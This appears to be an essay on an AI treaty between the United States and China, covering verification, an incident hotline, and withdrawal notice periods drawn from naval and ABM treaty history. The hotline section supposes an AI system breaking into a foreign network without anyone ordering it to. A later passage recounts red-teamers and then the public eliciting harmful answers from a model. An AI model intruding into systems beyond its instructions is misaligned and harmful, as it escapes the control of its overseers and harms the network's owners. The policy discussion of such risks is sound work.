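Researchers have started on some of the later steps. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Chinese and Western researchers that the Safe AI Forum published on November 24, examines how to turn broad goals into claims that another country can check, such as "Nobody at this site trained a model with more than 10^25 FLOP last year" rather than "our AI is safe." It discusses verification based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure, and stresses that the methods vary in maturity. It also considers how the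 two countries could advance research on tools that both would trust. That looks like a good early project, since engineers could test such tools on harmless models without exposing valuable ones.

Britain is trying to bring in more countries. Prime Minister Andy Burnham plans to use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use, his office announced on November 30. Such principles would give nobody much reason to rush training before signing, because they would not limit how much anyone could train.

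### How much a hotline could do

During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, American officials took nearly 12 hours to receive and decode one of Nikita Khrushchev's main offers. Washington and Moscow set up a direct line the following year. A similar line for AI incidents could be even more useful, because an AI system might break into a foreign network without anyone ordering it to, and the victim would have little time to work out what had happened. Experts cited in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) see room for the two countries to cooperate on cybersecurity and crisis management despite their mistrust.

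Suppose an American AI system breaks into a Chinese power company, and Beijing thinks an accident and an attack are equally likely. Suppose also that Washington would promptly report 80 percent of accidents and would falsely report 20 percent of attacks as accidents. The chance that the intrusion was an attack would then fall from 50 to 20 percent if Beijing received a report, and rise to 80 percent if it didn't.

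The second result is a drawback of having the channel. Washington's silence would otherwise mean nothing to Beijing, but the channel makes it look suspicious, even if the company responsible has not noticed that anything is wrong. Governments would therefore need to make companies report incidents quickly, and to treat a missing report as a reason to call the other side rather than as proof of an attack.

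A crisis channel works only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the country, China's defense minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Using the channel regularly for minor incidents might make officials more willing to answer in a serious one.

A working channel would probably do much to relieve crises that begin with accidents, and it would cost very little. It would barely reduce the motive for a preventive attack. If accidents caused half of all AI crises and the channel resolved half of those, the number of crises would fall by a quarter, and the rest would include those caused by fear of a decisive advantage.

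### How treaties end

In a July 2026 study, Finke surveyed how earlier agreements on weapons and the environment can end. None of them lists the conditions under which the treaty would have achieved its purpose and would end for all members. They mostly set rules for members that want to leave early.

| Agreement | Notice required | Who gave notice |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | 2 years | Japan, 1934 |
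| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | 3 months | North Korea, 1993 and 2003 |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972) | 6 months | United States, 2001 |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | 3 months | Nobody |
| START (1991) | 6 months | Nobody |
| Paris Agreement (2015) | 1 year, after the first 3 years | United States, twice |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (2017) | 12 months | Nobody |

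Finke recommends a fixed term of five years for an AI treaty. During that time, a new organization would propose conditions for raising the cap. These conditions would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties could not agree on the conditions after five years, they could extend the treaty for two more years or let it end.

Leaving the conditions until later is sensible, because nobody yet knows how to write good ones. Finke gives an example in which hired testers attacked an AI system for 3,000 hours. They sometimes got harmful answers, but none succeeded in all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded in all ten within five days. A treaty that had relaxed its limits after the first test would have done so too early. Companies would also work hard to meet whatever condition the treaty named,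 whether or not their AI had become safer.

The treaty is weakest if the parties disagree, because either government could end it after five years by rejecting every proposed condition. Companies that expected this would start preparing for the treaty to end in year four. It would be safer for the limits to continue unless both governments agreed to change them. That would remove the deadline, but a government that felt trapped might withdraw, adding to the danger from any chips and unused methods accumulated in the meantime.

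Finke would let a party withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. The figure comes from a scenario in which a country outside the treaty gets enough chips to train at the limit and starts building a data center. The fastest construction of a frontier data center so far took about four months, so members giving that much notice could leave in time to stay ahead. About 70 percent of the 86 international agreements in an earlier study required longer notice.

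This calculation accounts for the danger an outsider poses to the country that leaves, but not for how much warning the remaining party needs. The United States and China would probably still have large data centers under a treaty, and could train AI models in them without building anything. Four months' notice is long enough for both to prepare and start on the same day, which is much better than one starting by surprise. But a government that wanted a head start would have no reason to give notice.

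### Japan leaves the naval treaties

The Washington Naval Treaty allowed Japan three tons of battleships for every five allowed to the United States or Britain. It was to run until at least December 31, 1936, and any member could end it for everyone, on that date or later, by giving two years' notice. Japan gave notice on December 29, 1934, and the treaty ended on December 31, 1936. The London Naval Treaty of 1930, which limited smaller warships, expired the same day.

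Japan was preparing to exceed the treaty limits before they ended. Its designers started work in 1934 on the *Yamato*, a battleship nearly twice as heavy as the treaty allowed, and its shipyards were building support ships that Japan could quickly convert into aircraft carriers. Construction of the *Yamato* began in November 1937, and the ship entered service in December 1941.

The notice period passed without a war. The greater danger came later, because the United States could build far more ships than Japan once it decided to. In July 1940 Congress voted to enlarge the navy by about 70 percent. Japanese planners expected their fleet to fall from roughly 70 percent of the American fleet's strength in 1941 to about 30 percent in 1944. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941. The war in China and an American oil embargo were more immediate causes, but the naval race gave Japan a strong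 reason to attack before it fell further behind.

Japan had left a treaty that restrained its rival more than itself. Some of its admirals understood this, but others found the lower ratio humiliating. China could make the same mistake with AI. It has much less compute than the United States, so even a cap that Chinese leaders considered unfair might leave it less far behind than an open race would.

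### The United States leaves the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 restricted defenses against long-range missiles so that neither the United States nor the Soviet Union could escape retaliation. On December 13, 2001, President George W. Bush gave the required six months' notice that the United States would withdraw, citing the need for protection against terrorists and "rogue-state missile attacks." The withdrawal took effect on June 13, 2002.

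Vladimir Putin called the decision a mistake but said it did not threaten Russia's security. In May 2002, before the notice period had ended, the two presidents signed a new treaty reducing deployed nuclear warheads. The day after the withdrawal, Russia declared it was no longer bound by START II, which would have banned land-based missiles with multiple warheads but had never entered into force. The United States installed its first interceptor in Alaska in July 2004.

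The American withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 did not cause a crisis, probably because Russia had thousands of warheads and the new American defense could stop only a few. Relations were also unusually good after the September 11 attacks. The harm came later, in 2018, when Putin presented several new nuclear weapons designed to get past missile defenses and described them as a response to the withdrawal.

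Withdrawing from an AI treaty would be about as safe only if both sides were confident that the resumed race could not defeat their nuclear deterrents. They would also have much less time to react:

| Withdrawal | Notice | Time from notice to the first major result |
|---|---|---|
| Japan, 1934 | 2 years | 7 years, to the *Yamato* |
| United States, 2001 | 6 months | 2½ years, to the first interceptor |
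| AI treaty with Finke's notice period | 4 months | 5 months, to a run of 10^26 FLOP on 100,000 H100s |

A longer notice period would add some time only if the departing government respected it. Physical delays are more reliable. If a treaty kept most large groups of chips switched off and partly dismantled, with inspectors watching, a government that ignored the notice period would still need weeks or months to put them back to work. The inspectors should stay until the last day of notice, so that neither side has to guess whether the other has already started restoring its chips.

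Notice periods can also give diplomats time to change a government's mind. In March 1993 North Korea announced that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but after talks with Washington it suspended the decision one day before it would have taken effect. When it announced its withdrawal again in January 2003, it claimed it had already served 89 of the 90 days of notice and could leave the next day. An AI treaty should state that every announcement of withdrawal starts a new notice period.

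Finke would drop the right to withdraw if no outside country had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI. That might make a treaty look more permanent, but it would not keep a nuclear power from leaving. New START let either party withdraw with three months' notice, but in February 2023 Russia instead suspended its participation within days, stopped sharing data about its forces, and said that it would still keep to the limits.
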